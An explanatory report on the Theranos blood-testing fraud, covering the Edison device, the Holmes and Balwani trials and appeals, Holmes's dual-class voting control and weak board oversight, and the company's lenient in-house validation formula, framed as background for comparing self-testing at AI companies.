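# Theranos: founder ownership, the company's tests of its own device, and the lessons for AI companies

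## Theranos, its device and the court verdicts

Theranos was a private American blood-testing company. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and was its chief executive until 2018, the year it closed. She promised that a few drops of blood from a finger prick would replace the tubes drawn from a vein, and that Theranos's own small machine would run the tests, but the machine never ran most of them. Separate federal juries convicted Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of defrauding investors, and Balwani's jury also convicted him of defrauding patients.

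Theranos built the device, ran the laboratory that used it on patients and decided whether the results were good enough. Holmes held a large stake and nearly all the shareholder votes. Companies that develop the most capable AI models also test their own products for safety, and some have leaders with large stakes. The strength of the comparison depends on the details of what happened at Theranos.

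### From founding to closure

Theranos partnered with the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2010 to test patients in its stores, according to the federal appeals court that later heard the case (Nguyen, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*). The company otherwise stayed out of public view until 2013. On September 9 of that year, it announced testing centers inside Walgreens stores. According to the 2020 indictment, Theranos used the press release to offer any laboratory test a clinician might order from "as little as a few drops of blood", with results in hours. It also advertised the highest accuracy, and prices at least 50% below the published rates of Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans. The first centers opened in late 2013 in Palo Alto, California, and around Phoenix, Arizona.

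Theranos was short of money at the time of the launch. The company's controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $57 million and $92 million in those years. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that $15 million in cash remained. Theranos was spending up to $2 million a week, so the money could have run out in under two months. The company sold shares to new and existing investors in late 2013 and in 2014, and those sales became the core of the criminal case.

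Press reports in late 2015 described trouble in the laboratory and the limits of the device. Government inspectors made an unannounced visit at about the same time, and in 2016 Theranos voided every patient result from its own device. A grand jury indicted Holmes and Balwani in June 2018, and the company shut down that September.

### Three ways of testing a patient's blood

Theranos tested patients' blood in three ways, only one of which used a machine it had built, the Edison (also called the 3.5 or the TPS in court papers). Staff collected blood from a fingerstick in a tiny tube, the "nanotainer", and ran it on the Edison to measure substances such as vitamin B-12 or the thyroid hormone thyroxine. Theranos developed about 300 assays (procedures that each measure one substance in a sample) for small samples during Holmes's years there, but Nguyen found that the Edison only ever ran twelve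 of them, or 4%. It was also slow. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate in 2013 and 2014, testified that it handled one assay for one patient at a time, according to the summary in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*.

Theranos ran other fingerstick samples on third-party commercial analyzers that it had modified to handle small samples. A patient could therefore have the finger prick that the advertisements promised and still get a result from another company's equipment.

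Theranos also tested blood the conventional way, drawing it from a vein and running it on an ordinary commercial machine. A representative of Walgreens, its main partner, testified that the high share of vein draws was one reason the chain cut the number of stores offering the service. According to Cheung, the laboratory also sent some work to outside laboratories.

A wrong result from a Theranos center is evidence against the Edison only if the Edison produced it, and it was easy to confuse tests run on the Edison with those run on conventional technology. One patient testified that Theranos had reported her as HIV-positive and that two later tests showed she was not. Theranos ran its HIV tests on conventional technology, and Balwani's lawyers argued on appeal that prosecutors had at first thought otherwise.

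Theranos intended another device, the miniLab (or 4-series), to succeed the Edison and run a far wider range of tests in one box. The miniLab stayed in development and never tested a patient's sample. Theranos used several names for its analyzers, including "Edison", "miniLab" and "Theranos Sample Processing Unit", so a statement about "the Theranos device" could refer to a machine in clinical use or to a prototype.

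### How laboratories and regulators check a test

Before a laboratory uses a new test on patients, it carries out a validation, a study to show that the test is accurate and consistent enough. Staff typically run the same samples on the new method and an established one, and repeat some samples to see how much the results vary.

Quality control is the routine check of a test once it is in use. Before running patient samples, staff run a sample of known concentration and see whether the machine's result falls within an acceptable range.

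In proficiency testing, an outside body periodically sends a laboratory samples whose values only that body knows, and the laboratory measures them and reports its results.

A laboratory carries out its own validation and quality control and judges the results itself. Even proficiency testing depends on the laboratory's good faith, because it is informative about patients' results only if the laboratory runs the outside samples on the same machines it uses for patients' blood.

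Two federal agencies divided the oversight. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies and inspects clinical laboratories and can act against one that endangers patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including the machines and test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. Theranos did not fit neatly under either agency because it made a device but used it only in its own laboratory. At the time, the FDA generally chose not to enforce its device rules against tests that a laboratory designed and ran in-house, so Theranos could open to the public before the agency had reviewed the Edison. The indictment alleges that by late 2013 the FDA was requiring Theranos to apply for clearance or approval, while Holmes and Balwani were telling investors that the company was applying voluntarily.

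### The people

Holmes conceded that not everyone at Theranos reported to her directly but said that "ultimately all roads" led to her as chief executive. Balwani joined in September 2009, sat on the board, and became president and chief operating officer. He and Holmes were in a romantic relationship from 2004 to 2016. Who had been responsible for what was disputed at the two trials, but evidence at both showed that Balwani oversaw the patient laboratory's operations and handled the relationship with Walgreens. Daniel Young, a vice president, led much of the statistical work on the company's tests.

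Formal responsibility for patients' results lay with the laboratory director. Every clinical laboratory must have one, and the post requires scientific or medical qualifications. Several people held it at Theranos, and three of them matter most in the court record. Adam Rosendorff, a physician who had overseen laboratory testing at a children's hospital for five years, was director when the Walgreens service opened. Mark Pandori had been chief microbiologist at San Francisco's public health laboratory. Kingshuk Das arrived in March 2016, after the inspection, and spent nearly all his time on the company's response to CMS. All three came to doubt the Edison or the tests around it. Nguyen considered each of them qualified to testify as an expert, so their doubts are hard to attribute to inexperience.

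### The charges and the verdicts

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception) and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The indictment had twelve counts, some alleging fraud against investors and others alleging fraud against patients. Judge Edward Davila split the case into two trials after Holmes said Balwani had abused her during their relationship, which Balwani denied. Holmes's trial began in late 2021 and Balwani's in early 2022, and each lasted nearly four months.

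| Count | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy against investors, 2010–2015 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy against patients, 2013–2016 | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3–5 | Wire fraud, three investors who bought in late 2013 | No verdict (jury divided) | Guilty |
| 6–8 | Wire fraud, three investors who bought in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud, patients | Dismissed during trial | Guilty |
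| 10–12 | Wire fraud, patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

Holmes was convicted on four counts and Balwani on all twelve. The government dropped Count 9 against Holmes on November 19, 2021, the day it finished presenting its case and she began to testify (Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, *Elizabeth A. Holmes*).

Holmes's jury acquitted her on the patient counts. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and the jury decided only that the government had not proved those charges, not that the tests worked. Balwani's jury heard evidence that linked him to sending inaccurate results and buying advertisements for the Arizona centers.

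Prosecutors accused Holmes and Balwani of lying to investors about revenue, military work, the Walgreens partnership and endorsements from drug companies, as well as about the device, so a jury could convict without deciding how accurate the Edison was. The appeals court held that Das's conclusions about the Edison were expert opinion, and that the trial judge should have tested their reliability before the jury heard them. It considered the error harmless, partly because other former employees had reported similar problems and partly because Das's testimony was not essential to proving the other lies. The verdicts establish that Holmes and Balwani deceived investors, but the laboratory's own data are better evidence of the device's accuracy.

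### Sentences, restitution and appeals

In November 2022 Judge Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison (eleven and a quarter years), and in December he sentenced Balwani to 155 months (just under thirteen years). The guideline range for both was 135 to 168 months, so Holmes's sentence was at the bottom of the range. In May 2023 Davila ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution, and each is liable for the full amount until the victims are repaid. About $397 million was for twelve investors, and $54.5 million was for Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway. The largest amount, $125 million, was for the media owner Rupert Murdoch.

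For sentencing, however, Davila had put the loss at $120 million. This was less than the restitution because he had to give the defendants credit for whatever value the shares kept after the fraud came to light. For restitution, he ordered repayment of the whole investment. The appeals court thought he should have considered a credit there too, but it left the amount unchanged because the investors had never had a real chance to sell.

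On February 24, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the convictions, sentences and restitution in Nguyen's first opinion, *USA v. Holmes* (2025). The same three judges reached the same outcome in an amended opinion on December 22, 2025. The revised passage concerns an investor who testified at Balwani's trial that Holmes had said on a call that Theranos devices were in use on military medevac helicopters. A recording showed that she had not said so explicitly. In February the court treated the testimony as an honest slip of memory. In December it assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors had a duty to correct the testimony, but rejected Balwani's claim because at least two other witnesses had given the jury similar accounts.

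Balwani took that point to the Supreme Court in May 2026, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had applied the wrong standard of review to the uncorrected testimony, as Law360 reported in *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*. The Court's docket for *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that the government waived its right to respond and that the justices were due to consider the petition on September 28. They declined to hear it in October, as Law360 reported in *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, so his conviction and sentence stand.

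Holmes has been in prison since May 2023. In January 2026, with almost six years of her sentence left, she asked the Trump administration to commute it, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). Eight months later, the Justice Department notified victims that she is to leave prison on August 23, 2027. She is to move to the Austin Transitional Center in Del Valle, Texas, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026).

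## Who owned and controlled Theranos

In early 2014 Holmes owned just over half of Theranos's shares, and a new class of stock gave her more than 99% of the votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, gave both figures in the *Complaint* (2018) that opened its civil fraud case. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but Theranos itself had told the press that she held a controlling share.

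### Holmes's stake

Between 2013 and 2015, Holmes earned roughly $200,000 to $390,000 a year, a modest salary for the head of a company that investors valued in the billions. In the same period she exercised options to buy about 53.7 million shares at a price fixed earlier. She never sold any of her stock.

At its peak Theranos was valued at $9 billion, and Holmes owned around half of it, Fortune (2015) reported. Her stake was therefore worth about $4.5 billion, a figure that Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, also gave, citing Forbes. A 1% change in the company's value changed her wealth by about $45 million, more than 115 years of her highest salary. These were paper values, since Theranos was private and she could not sell her shares on a stock exchange. The shares would keep their price only as long as investors believed in the company.

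Holmes bought some of her shares on credit. Theranos let her exercise options without paying upfront, which left her owing the company about $25 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *WSJ*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The company's creditors later sued her over three promissory notes, alleging that she had paid nothing. Dark Daily, a news site for clinical laboratories, listed the notes as $9.2 million from August 2011, $7.6 million from December 2011 and $9.1 million from December 2013. The board, which supervised Holmes, had extended the due date of each note by five years, according to Telecare Aware's *Theranos update*.

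### Balwani's stake

Balwani risked his own money on Theranos before he worked there. In 2009 the company could barely make its payroll, according to the *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), the U.S. Attorney's Office's answer to Holmes's appeal. Balwani agreed to guarantee a multimillion-dollar line of credit, so he would have to repay the lender if Theranos could not. He joined the company shortly afterwards.

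Accounts differ on how much Balwani put in. Dark Daily reported that he bought $5 million in stock and underwrote a $13 million loan to the company. Fortune (2022) reported an investment of $4.6 million in its account of the closing argument by Balwani's lawyer, Jeffrey Coopersmith. According to Court TV's *Final arguments unfold in second act of Theranos trial drama*, Coopersmith said in the same closing that Balwani put in about $15 million of his own money between 2009 and 2011. Some of the difference may come from counting the loan he guaranteed, which did not buy shares.

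Coopersmith also told the jury that Balwani's stake had once been worth $500 million and that he had never sold it. At a $9 billion valuation, $500 million is between 5% and 6% of the company, and about a hundred times what he seems to have paid for his stock. Coopersmith offered Balwani's decision not to sell as evidence that he sincerely believed in the device, since a man who knew it was a sham would have had reason to sell. The stake also shows how much Balwani stood to lose if the company admitted to a serious problem.

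### One hundred votes a share

Theranos needed to sell a lot of new stock after the Walgreens launch, and each sale would have reduced Holmes's percentage of the company. In early 2014 she persuaded the board and shareholders to split every existing share into five and to create Class B shares, which only she would hold. Each Class B share carried 100 votes, compared with one for an ordinary Class A share.

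Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 50 of them. If each of the founder's shares carries 100 votes and each of the others carries one, the founder has 5,000 of the 5,050 votes, or 99%. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes on each, has *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes.

Structures like this are common among technology companies, but Theranos's was extreme. In a typical version, insiders' shares might carry ten votes each, according to an opinion from the courts of Delaware, the state whose law governed Theranos. The formula shows how much difference the extra votes make.

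| Votes per founder share | Founder's votes with half the shares | Ownership at which the founder's votes fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Holmes's shares carried 100 votes each, so she could have let her stake fall to just over 1% of the company and still outvoted everyone else combined.

The new shares came after the launch, however, so they don't explain who was in charge in September 2013. When the Forbes columnist Peter Cohan suggested that Holmes had taken control away from shareholders, Theranos replied that she already owned a controlling stake, according to MedCity News' *Did Elizabeth Holmes take away too much power from Theranos shareholders*. With just over half the stock, she would have won an ordinary shareholder vote at one vote per share.

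Class B stock made Holmes's control much harder to lose. Theranos went on to raise more than $700 million. At a $9 billion valuation, that much new stock is about 8% of the company, which would reduce a 51% stake to about 47% if its holder bought none of the new stock. Holmes's options could offset some of this dilution, but with Class B shares it no longer threatened her control.

There is a dispute over how well the other shareholders understood the change. Cohan complained that the letter announcing it did not explain how far power would shift, and one shareholder told Cohan he had never signed a consent form. Theranos answered that it had fully informed shareholders and that the plan needed approval from a majority of the stock held by people independent of Holmes. The SEC alleged that shareholders had only a few days to decide. These accounts are compatible, because a majority can approve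 a plan it has had little time to study.

### What the votes meant for the board

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Holmes was the chief executive whom the board supervised, but she also had the votes to choose the board. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told Cohan that if directors try to fire someone in her position, "the CEO can replace the board before that happens."

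The same problem applied to an independent review of the technology. A majority of directors could have voted to commission one, but they would have risked their seats when Holmes objected. In practice, they asked her to arrange it. After the Wall Street Journal published its first critical article in October 2015, the lawyer David Boies, who joined the board that year, urged Holmes to have an outside party verify the technology. C. Evan Stewart, a New York lawyer, recounted in *Why Lawyer-Directors Are a Bad Idea* (2021) that there had been no progress by the new year. California Healthline's *While Theranos’ Board Can Give Advice, Founder Elizabeth Holmes Doesn’t Have To*, a digest of a New York Times article, said that boards at founder-controlled companies have little real power, even over who should be chief executive.

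Wayne Guay, an accounting professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that the dual-class structure was to blame. He favored "sunset" provisions, under which a founder's extra votes expire once a company has grown. James Angel, a finance specialist at Georgetown University, was less sure. He argued that most shareholders in large companies own too little to influence anything, and that a single powerful owner can be an advantage. He cited Ford, which the founding family controls through special shares and which, unlike General Motors, survived the 2008 recession without going bankrupt.

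Neither argument quite fits Theranos at the time of the 2013 launch. Holmes controlled the company then because she owned so much of it, so a strict rule of one vote per share would have left her in control. A sunset clause on the Class B shares would have changed nothing, because those shares did not yet exist.

### The attempt to replace Holmes

The board once decided to remove Elizabeth Holmes. In 2007, Avie Tevanian, a director and former Apple executive, challenged Holmes's optimistic revenue forecasts, which relied on deals that never came through. Holmes asked the board's chair, Donald Lucas, to obtain Tevanian's resignation, and Tevanian left, according to Business Ethics (2018).

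A few months later, in 2008, the head of sales and marketing and the company's general counsel took the same concern to Lucas, who called an emergency meeting. The directors concluded that Holmes was too young and inexperienced and decided to replace her. She apologized and promised to be more open with them, and after about two hours they let her stay.

The story comes from John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, whose book relied on a former director for its account of the meeting. Carreyrou told the same story at Stanford, where, according to Waikar (2018), he said the directors wanted the company "to be led by an adult". He added that Holmes later prevented another attempt by multiplying her votes. That may have been one of her reasons for the Class B shares, but they came about six years after the meeting, and the SEC gave a more immediate reason, the coming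 sale of stock.

At least in 2008, the directors thought they could dismiss Holmes, but they were persuaded not to. Their complaint was about revenue, and none of the accounts describes the board asking whether the blood tests worked.

### Medical expertise on the board

By 2015 the board had twelve members, according to the Good Governance Institute's *Theranos* (2018). Holmes chaired it and Balwani had a seat. Most of the others had become known through government or military service, including former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz.

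Kokalitcheva (2015) noted in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology* that only two directors were physicians. They were William Foege, an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Bill Frist, a surgeon and former senator. Theranos cited both backgrounds, along with an engineer and a separate medical advisory board, when Reingold (2015) questioned the board's expertise in Fortune. The directors therefore had some medical knowledge, but surgery and epidemiology are different from laboratory medicine, whose specialists learn how to tell whether an assay is reliable. Reingold also found nobody on the board with formal training in accounting or auditing. In late October 2015, after the Journal's article, the company reorganized the board and set up a separate medical one.

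Two former directors later described under oath how little they had asked. Shultz and Gary Roughead, a retired admiral, gave depositions in a lawsuit involving Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund that had bought Theranos stock. MedCity News' *Theranos board* reported that both had believed the Edison could run all of the company's tests. Shultz said that he "didn't probe into" whether it worked as advertised, even after press reports that it did not. "Since I didn't know, I didn't have anything to look into," he testified. Roughead said he lacked the information to judge whether the reports were true.

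Holmes's voting control only partly explains the board's weak oversight. She could replace a director who voted against her, but the share structure did not stop Shultz or Roughead from asking to see a validation report. Carreyrou called the board "make-believe" because of her voting control, but the depositions suggest that some directors would have been poor supervisors under any voting rules. A Theranos spokesperson pointed out that none of the three former directors who had given depositions claimed that the company had misled them.

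### Equity among those who judged the tests

Daniel Young and the scientists under him had more influence than any outside director over whether an assay passed validation. How much Theranos stock they held is unclear. In its complaint, the SEC gave Holmes's salary and options but no such figures for Young, the laboratory directors or the scientists.

The Mountain View Voice reported that Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director at the time of the launch, agreed under cross-examination that his salary was $240,000 a year. That was within the range of Holmes's own pay. It is unclear whether he also had stock options. Startups often pay employees partly in options, so some of the people who approved Theranos assays may well have held them, but this doesn't prove that any of them stood to gain from an approval.

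Holmes and Balwani could influence the laboratory through appointments, regardless of how much stock its staff held. When Rosendorff, the laboratory director, resigned in November 2014, Theranos replaced him with Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Dhawan visited the laboratory twice and worked for the company for about ten hours that year. Kingshuk Das, who later became director, reported directly to Holmes. The director was legally responsible for patients' results but depended on Holmes and Balwani for the job.

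It is also unclear how much equity the outside directors received. Boies's law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, began representing Theranos in 2011 and took half of its fees in stock, which gave it a stake worth millions of dollars that depended on its client's reputation. Estimates of that stake differ. Stewart, drawing on Boies's interview with the New York Times, put it at about 400,000 shares, worth some $7 million at the peak. According to Telecare Aware's *The Theranos Story, ch. 26*, a source told the Wall Street Journal that it was more than 300,000 shares, worth $4.5 million at $15 each.

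Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics professor at New York University, said that taking stock as a fee is "not categorically forbidden" but needs close monitoring to protect the client. Boies saw no conflict, arguing that a client can only gain when its lawyer has another reason to look after it. That argument works for a lawyer who is only an advocate, but Boies was also a director. He had a duty to the shareholders, who needed to know whether the tests worked, while his firm was defending the company against reporters who said the tests did not work.

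Stewart's figures for the firm's stock imply a peak price of about $17.50 a share. If the SEC's count of Holmes's 53.7 million options also reflects the five-for-one split, the shares she bought with them were worth about $940 million at the peak, before subtracting what she owed for them. That is roughly a fifth of her total stake.

### What a failed validation would have cost in autumn 2013

With no revenue, Theranos depended on money from investors and partners, and the $15 million it had left in November 2013 could have run out in under two months. The SEC reported about $30 million for late 2013, but it counted short-term securities and didn't give an exact date. At Theranos's highest rate of spending, $30 million would have lasted only about 15 weeks. Holmes knew how little money was left because the company's senior finance employee reported to her and updated her every week.

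Walgreens was the most obvious source of money. Holmes had promised that Theranos would be ready to test patients by September 2013, and Walgreens made its next payment conditional on the launch, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. At the end of 2013, after the first centers had opened, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early. It eventually put $140 million into Theranos, Fortune (2021) reported from Holmes's trial. The other retail partner, Safeway, was already losing interest because Theranos had not delivered the single small machine Holmes had promised in 2010.

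A delay to the launch would therefore have held up the Walgreens payment when Theranos could cover at most a few months of costs. It would also have left the company with little to show the investors it approached that winter. In December, Holmes sent existing shareholders the launch press release and a favorable newspaper article, and offered them the chance to buy more stock.

The payment depended on opening the service, though, and Theranos could do that without a working Edison by running tests on other companies' machines, as it did for most tests. Walgreens executives believed that a Theranos device would handle the great majority of tests, and the SEC alleged that they would not have paid early had they known otherwise. Theranos opened on time, kept quiet about the machines, and received the money, which it could have lost by admitting that the Edison had failed its validation. Holmes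 went ahead with the launch over the objections of some of her scientists.

Theranos might have survived an honest delay in September 2013. Investors were eager enough to invest more than $700 million over the next two years, and Balwani had rescued the company once before. But Holmes could not have counted on that help at the time. If the money had run out, her half of the company and Balwani's stake would have been worth little or nothing.

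### The 2018 settlement

Holmes began to give up shares in 2017, when Theranos offered its most recent investors additional stock if they promised not to sue. She returned some of her own shares so that the exchange would not dilute the other shareholders. Fortune (2017) reported that holders of more than 99% of the eligible shares accepted. Under the plan, Holmes was to give up her majority stake, according to Fierce Biotech. She still had voting control because each of her remaining Class B shares carried 100 votes.

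She lost that control on March 14, 2018, when she settled with the SEC. She agreed to convert her Class B shares into ordinary Class A shares and to return the remaining 18.9 million shares she had obtained during the alleged fraud. She also accepted a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). The ban did not remove her from Theranos, which was private. Balwani did not settle, and the SEC took its case against him to court.

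Holmes kept some stock but was unlikely to make money from it. If Theranos was sold or closed, investors' preferred shares entitled them to get back more than $750 million before she received anything.

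## How Theranos validated its own blood tests

The Edison ran twelve kinds of test on patients, and Theranos decided for itself whether each was accurate enough to use. Master (2021) reviewed the company's documents for the prosecution and found that its formula was more lenient than the standard one (*Supplement to Expert Report of Stephen Master, MD, PhD, FCAP, FAACC*). By the standard formula, only one of the twelve tests clearly passed.

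### What a laboratory has to show

Under the federal rule on new tests, CMS's *§ 493.1253* (2015), a laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared machine without modifying it only has to confirm that the machine performs as well there as it did for the manufacturer. A laboratory that modifies the machine or develops its own method must first establish for itself how well the test performs before it reports any patient's result. The rule was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 493.1253*, an online copy of the regulations.

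The Edison tests came under the more demanding requirement because Theranos had developed them. The fingerstick tests on commercial analyzers did too, because Theranos had altered FDA-approved Siemens machines to accept small samples in "micro-cups". Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director at the launch, testified that the machines lost their approved status once altered, according to MassDevice's *Former Theranos lab director takes the stand, says Elizabeth Holmes was nervous*.

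To check accuracy, staff compare the new test with an established one, the reference method. The average difference between the two is the bias.

A precision check repeats one sample on different days and machines. Theranos reported in undated slides that it ran its estradiol test on three cartridges a day for three days at each of three concentrations. The coefficient of variation (CV), the scatter as a percentage of the average, was 8% at the highest concentration, 14% at the middle one and 11% at the lowest. The slides also give readings from 24 analyzers, apparently of the same sample, that range from 57 to 86 picograms per milliliter. The highest reading is about 50% above the lowest, and the CV across the machines works out to about 13%.

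Staff then find the reportable range, the values the test can measure reliably. They also need a reference range, the values expected in healthy people, so a doctor can tell whether a result is abnormal. For an in-house or modified test, they must also work out the smallest amount it can detect and whether other substances in the blood interfere with it. The laboratory bases its routine quality control on all these findings.

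CMS also requires the laboratory to document its validation, and Theranos did not always have the documents. Inspectors who visited its laboratory in Scottsdale, Arizona, in April 2015 found no data showing full validation of three instruments, according to a presentation by LSUHSC, a medical university in Louisiana. Theranos replied that it had validated the instruments in California before shipping them. It then repeated the validation and supplied the data, and the inspectors accepted the correction. That September, two FDA investigators cited the company for failing to validate a device's design "under actual or simulated use conditions" (Singh and Pilcher, 2015, *Form FDA-483*).

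Under the rule on new tests, a laboratory has to establish how accurate and precise its test is. The rule sets no minimum accuracy for using the test, so the laboratory chooses its own.

### Who wrote the reports and who approved them

Under the same regulations, the laboratory director must approve, sign and date every testing procedure before staff use it. The director does not have to run the experiments, and at Theranos research scientists did much of that work. In July 2013, two months before the launch, Gangakhedkar, a long-serving company scientist, divided six tests among three colleagues and attached a draft validation plan (*MTP assays*, 2013). The three were to fine-tune the tests, write the operating procedures and train the patient laboratory's staff, with guidance from the scientists who had developed the tests.

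The people who developed a test therefore helped decide how to check it. Some overlap is hard to avoid with an in-house method, because at first only its developers know how to run it. But the overlap makes the director's approval more important, since the director is the first person in the process who did not build the test.

Staff from the patient laboratory also helped validate the tests. In an internal Theranos (2014) email, an executive wrote that the people in the laboratory and in research who had run validation for one project should sign a trade-secret agreement. The executive thought that Rosendorff was the only person in the patient laboratory who needed to know the "secret sauce". Laboratory staff who did not know how a method worked could not easily question its validation.

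Regulators held the lab's director accountable when something went wrong. Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, was director when the late 2015 inspection ended, and CMS held him responsible for every deficiency its inspectors had cited.

### Bias, CV and allowable error

Bias and CV come directly from the measurements:

bias = (average result − reference value) / reference value × 100%

CV = standard deviation / average result × 100%

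The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. If the results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

The laboratory must also decide how large an error it can tolerate. This limit is the total allowable error, or TEa. With a TEa of 30%, a sample whose true value is 100 may give any result from 70 to 130, and a result outside that range counts as a failure. The sigma value combines the three figures:

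sigma = (TEa − bias) / CV

Bias is always positive in this formula, whether the test reads high or low. Sigma is then the number of standard deviations between the average result and the nearer limit. A test with a TEa of 30%, a bias of 10% and a CV of 5% has a sigma of 4, so only a result far from the average would fall outside the limit.

Sigma values came into laboratory medicine in the early 1970s. On the scale that Master used, a value above 5 is excellent, above 4 is good, between 2 and 3 is poor, and below 2 is unacceptable. Westgard, a quality-control website, gives 3 as the minimum for stable operation.

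### The formula Theranos used

The standard way to judge a test is to add its bias to twice its coefficient of variation (CV) and check that the total is within the total allowable error. Theranos added the CV only once. Master found this looser formula throughout the company's validation documents and in its response to the inspection by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

Standard rule: bias + 2 × CV ≤ TEa

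Theranos rule: bias + CV ≤ TEa

Subtracting the bias from both sides of each rule and dividing by the CV gives the minimum sigma a test needs to pass. That minimum is 2 under the standard rule but only 1 under the Theranos rule. Theranos could therefore approve tests with sigma values between 1 and 2, which count as unacceptable on the usual scale.

Theranos would have accepted a hypothetical test with a TEa of 30%, a bias of 10% and a CV of 20%, because 10% + 20% = 30%. The standard rule doubles the CV, so the total is 10% + 40% = 50%, and the test fails because this is well above the 30% limit. Its sigma is (30 − 10) / 20 = 1.0.

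For a sample with a true value of 100, this test gives results that average 110, with a standard deviation of about 20. About 16% of results would be above 130, which is one standard deviation above the average, and about 2% would be below 70, which is two standard deviations below it. About 18% of patients would therefore get a result that was wrong by more than the laboratory's own limit of 30%.

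The exact share depends on how much of the error is bias. It is between 16% and 32% at a sigma of 1, and between about 2% and 5% at a sigma of 2.

The looser rule also made failures in proficiency testing more likely. Master estimated that if Theranos ran 15 tests that only just met its formula, two or three would fail each round by chance, assuming the outside body's limits were about as strict as the company's. Passing requires a score of 80%, so in a round of five samples, a test fails if it gets two or more wrong. A test with a 16% error rate has about an 18% chance of failing, so 15 such tests would average about 2.8 failures per round. At a 5% error rate, they would average about one failure every three rounds.

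### The twelve Edison tests

Master calculated sigma values for all twelve Edison tests from the allowable total error (TEa), bias and coefficient of variation (CV) that Theranos had reported. The table gives the lowest sigma value for each test as Theranos first described it. The last column gives later or alternative values.

| Edison test | Sigma | Theranos rule (at least 1) | Standard rule (at least 2) | Other values |
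|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total testosterone | 0.90 | Fail | Fail | 2.8 with a TEa of 25% instead of 10% |
| hCG (pregnancy hormone) | 1.00 | Pass | Fail | 1.77 at medium levels; 0.54 with a later cartridge |
| Total PSA (prostate marker) | 1.01 | Pass | Fail | |
| Vitamin B-12 | 1.09 | Pass | Fail | |
| TSH (thyroid-stimulating hormone) | 1.11 | Pass | Fail | |
| Estradiol | 1.12 | Pass | Fail | |
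| Vitamin D | 1.47 | Pass | Fail | |
| Free T4 (thyroxine) | 1.49 | Pass | Fail | 3.83 at higher levels |
| Total T4 | 1.58 | Pass | Fail | |
| Total T3 (another thyroid hormone) | 1.61 | Pass | Fail | 2.14 after changes to the test |
| SHBG (a protein that binds sex hormones) | 1.79 | Pass | Fail | |
| Prolactin | 2.49 | Pass | Pass | |

Eleven of the twelve tests pass the Theranos rule, and only one passes the standard rule. Master gave the sigma values but not these counts, which come from comparing each value with the two thresholds. If the best figure is used for every test, four pass the standard rule, though free T4 passes only in its higher range and testosterone only with a wider limit.

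The count shows how the tests measured up on Theranos's own numbers. It does not exactly reconstruct the decisions Theranos made before it used the tests, because the company produced some of those numbers later. Some of the values, including those for vitamin D and total T4, draw on figures it sent to CMS in 2016.

Testosterone fails even the Theranos rule because the company had set an unusually strict error limit of 10%. Master called that limit "laudably stringent" and recalculated with the 25% that New York State uses in its proficiency testing. For prolactin, Theranos allowed an error of 30%. With New York's 25%, the sigma would fall from 2.49 to about 2.1, so prolactin, the only test that passed the standard rule, would barely have passed.

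Five of the twelve values lie between 1.00 and 1.12, just above the Theranos threshold. Values would tend to cluster this way if scientists stopped improving a test once it passed, or set the limit after seeing the data. Twelve values are too few to rule out chance, and it is unclear when Theranos set each limit.

### Fingerstick blood on modified machines

The fingerstick tests that Theranos ran on modified Siemens machines relied on finger blood giving the same results as blood from a vein. Theranos compared the two in its validation studies. The usual summary of such a comparison is R², which is 1 when the two sets of results, plotted against each other, form a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Master rarely saw a value below about 0.90 and considered at least 0.98 typical for routine chemistry tests.

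For bicarbonate, R² was 0.07, so the fingerstick result was almost unrelated to the established one, and for sodium it was 0.41. In a separate comparison between Theranos's sodium test and an FDA-approved commercial one, R² was 0.58. R² can be misleadingly low when all the samples have similar values, so Master compared the 0.58 with a 2016 result from his own laboratory, where two established commercial sodium tests had an R² of 0.84.

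The potassium errors could have sent healthy people to a hospital. The fingerstick test gave readings above 6 millimoles per liter, a level that doctors treat as critical, for 6.2% of the samples that the established method measured as normal. Red blood cells hold far more potassium than the fluid around them, so cells that break during a finger prick can raise the reading. Laboratory specialists had publicly predicted this kind of error. The potassium test also missed the company's own target for bias at the levels where doctors make decisions.

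Estradiol results from finger and vein blood agreed well, so fingerstick blood was not the problem for that test, but the Edison measured estradiol too imprecisely for this to help. Of the 18 Theranos tests he discussed, Master thought only two could be acceptable for patients, the calcium test and, with some changes, the chloride test.

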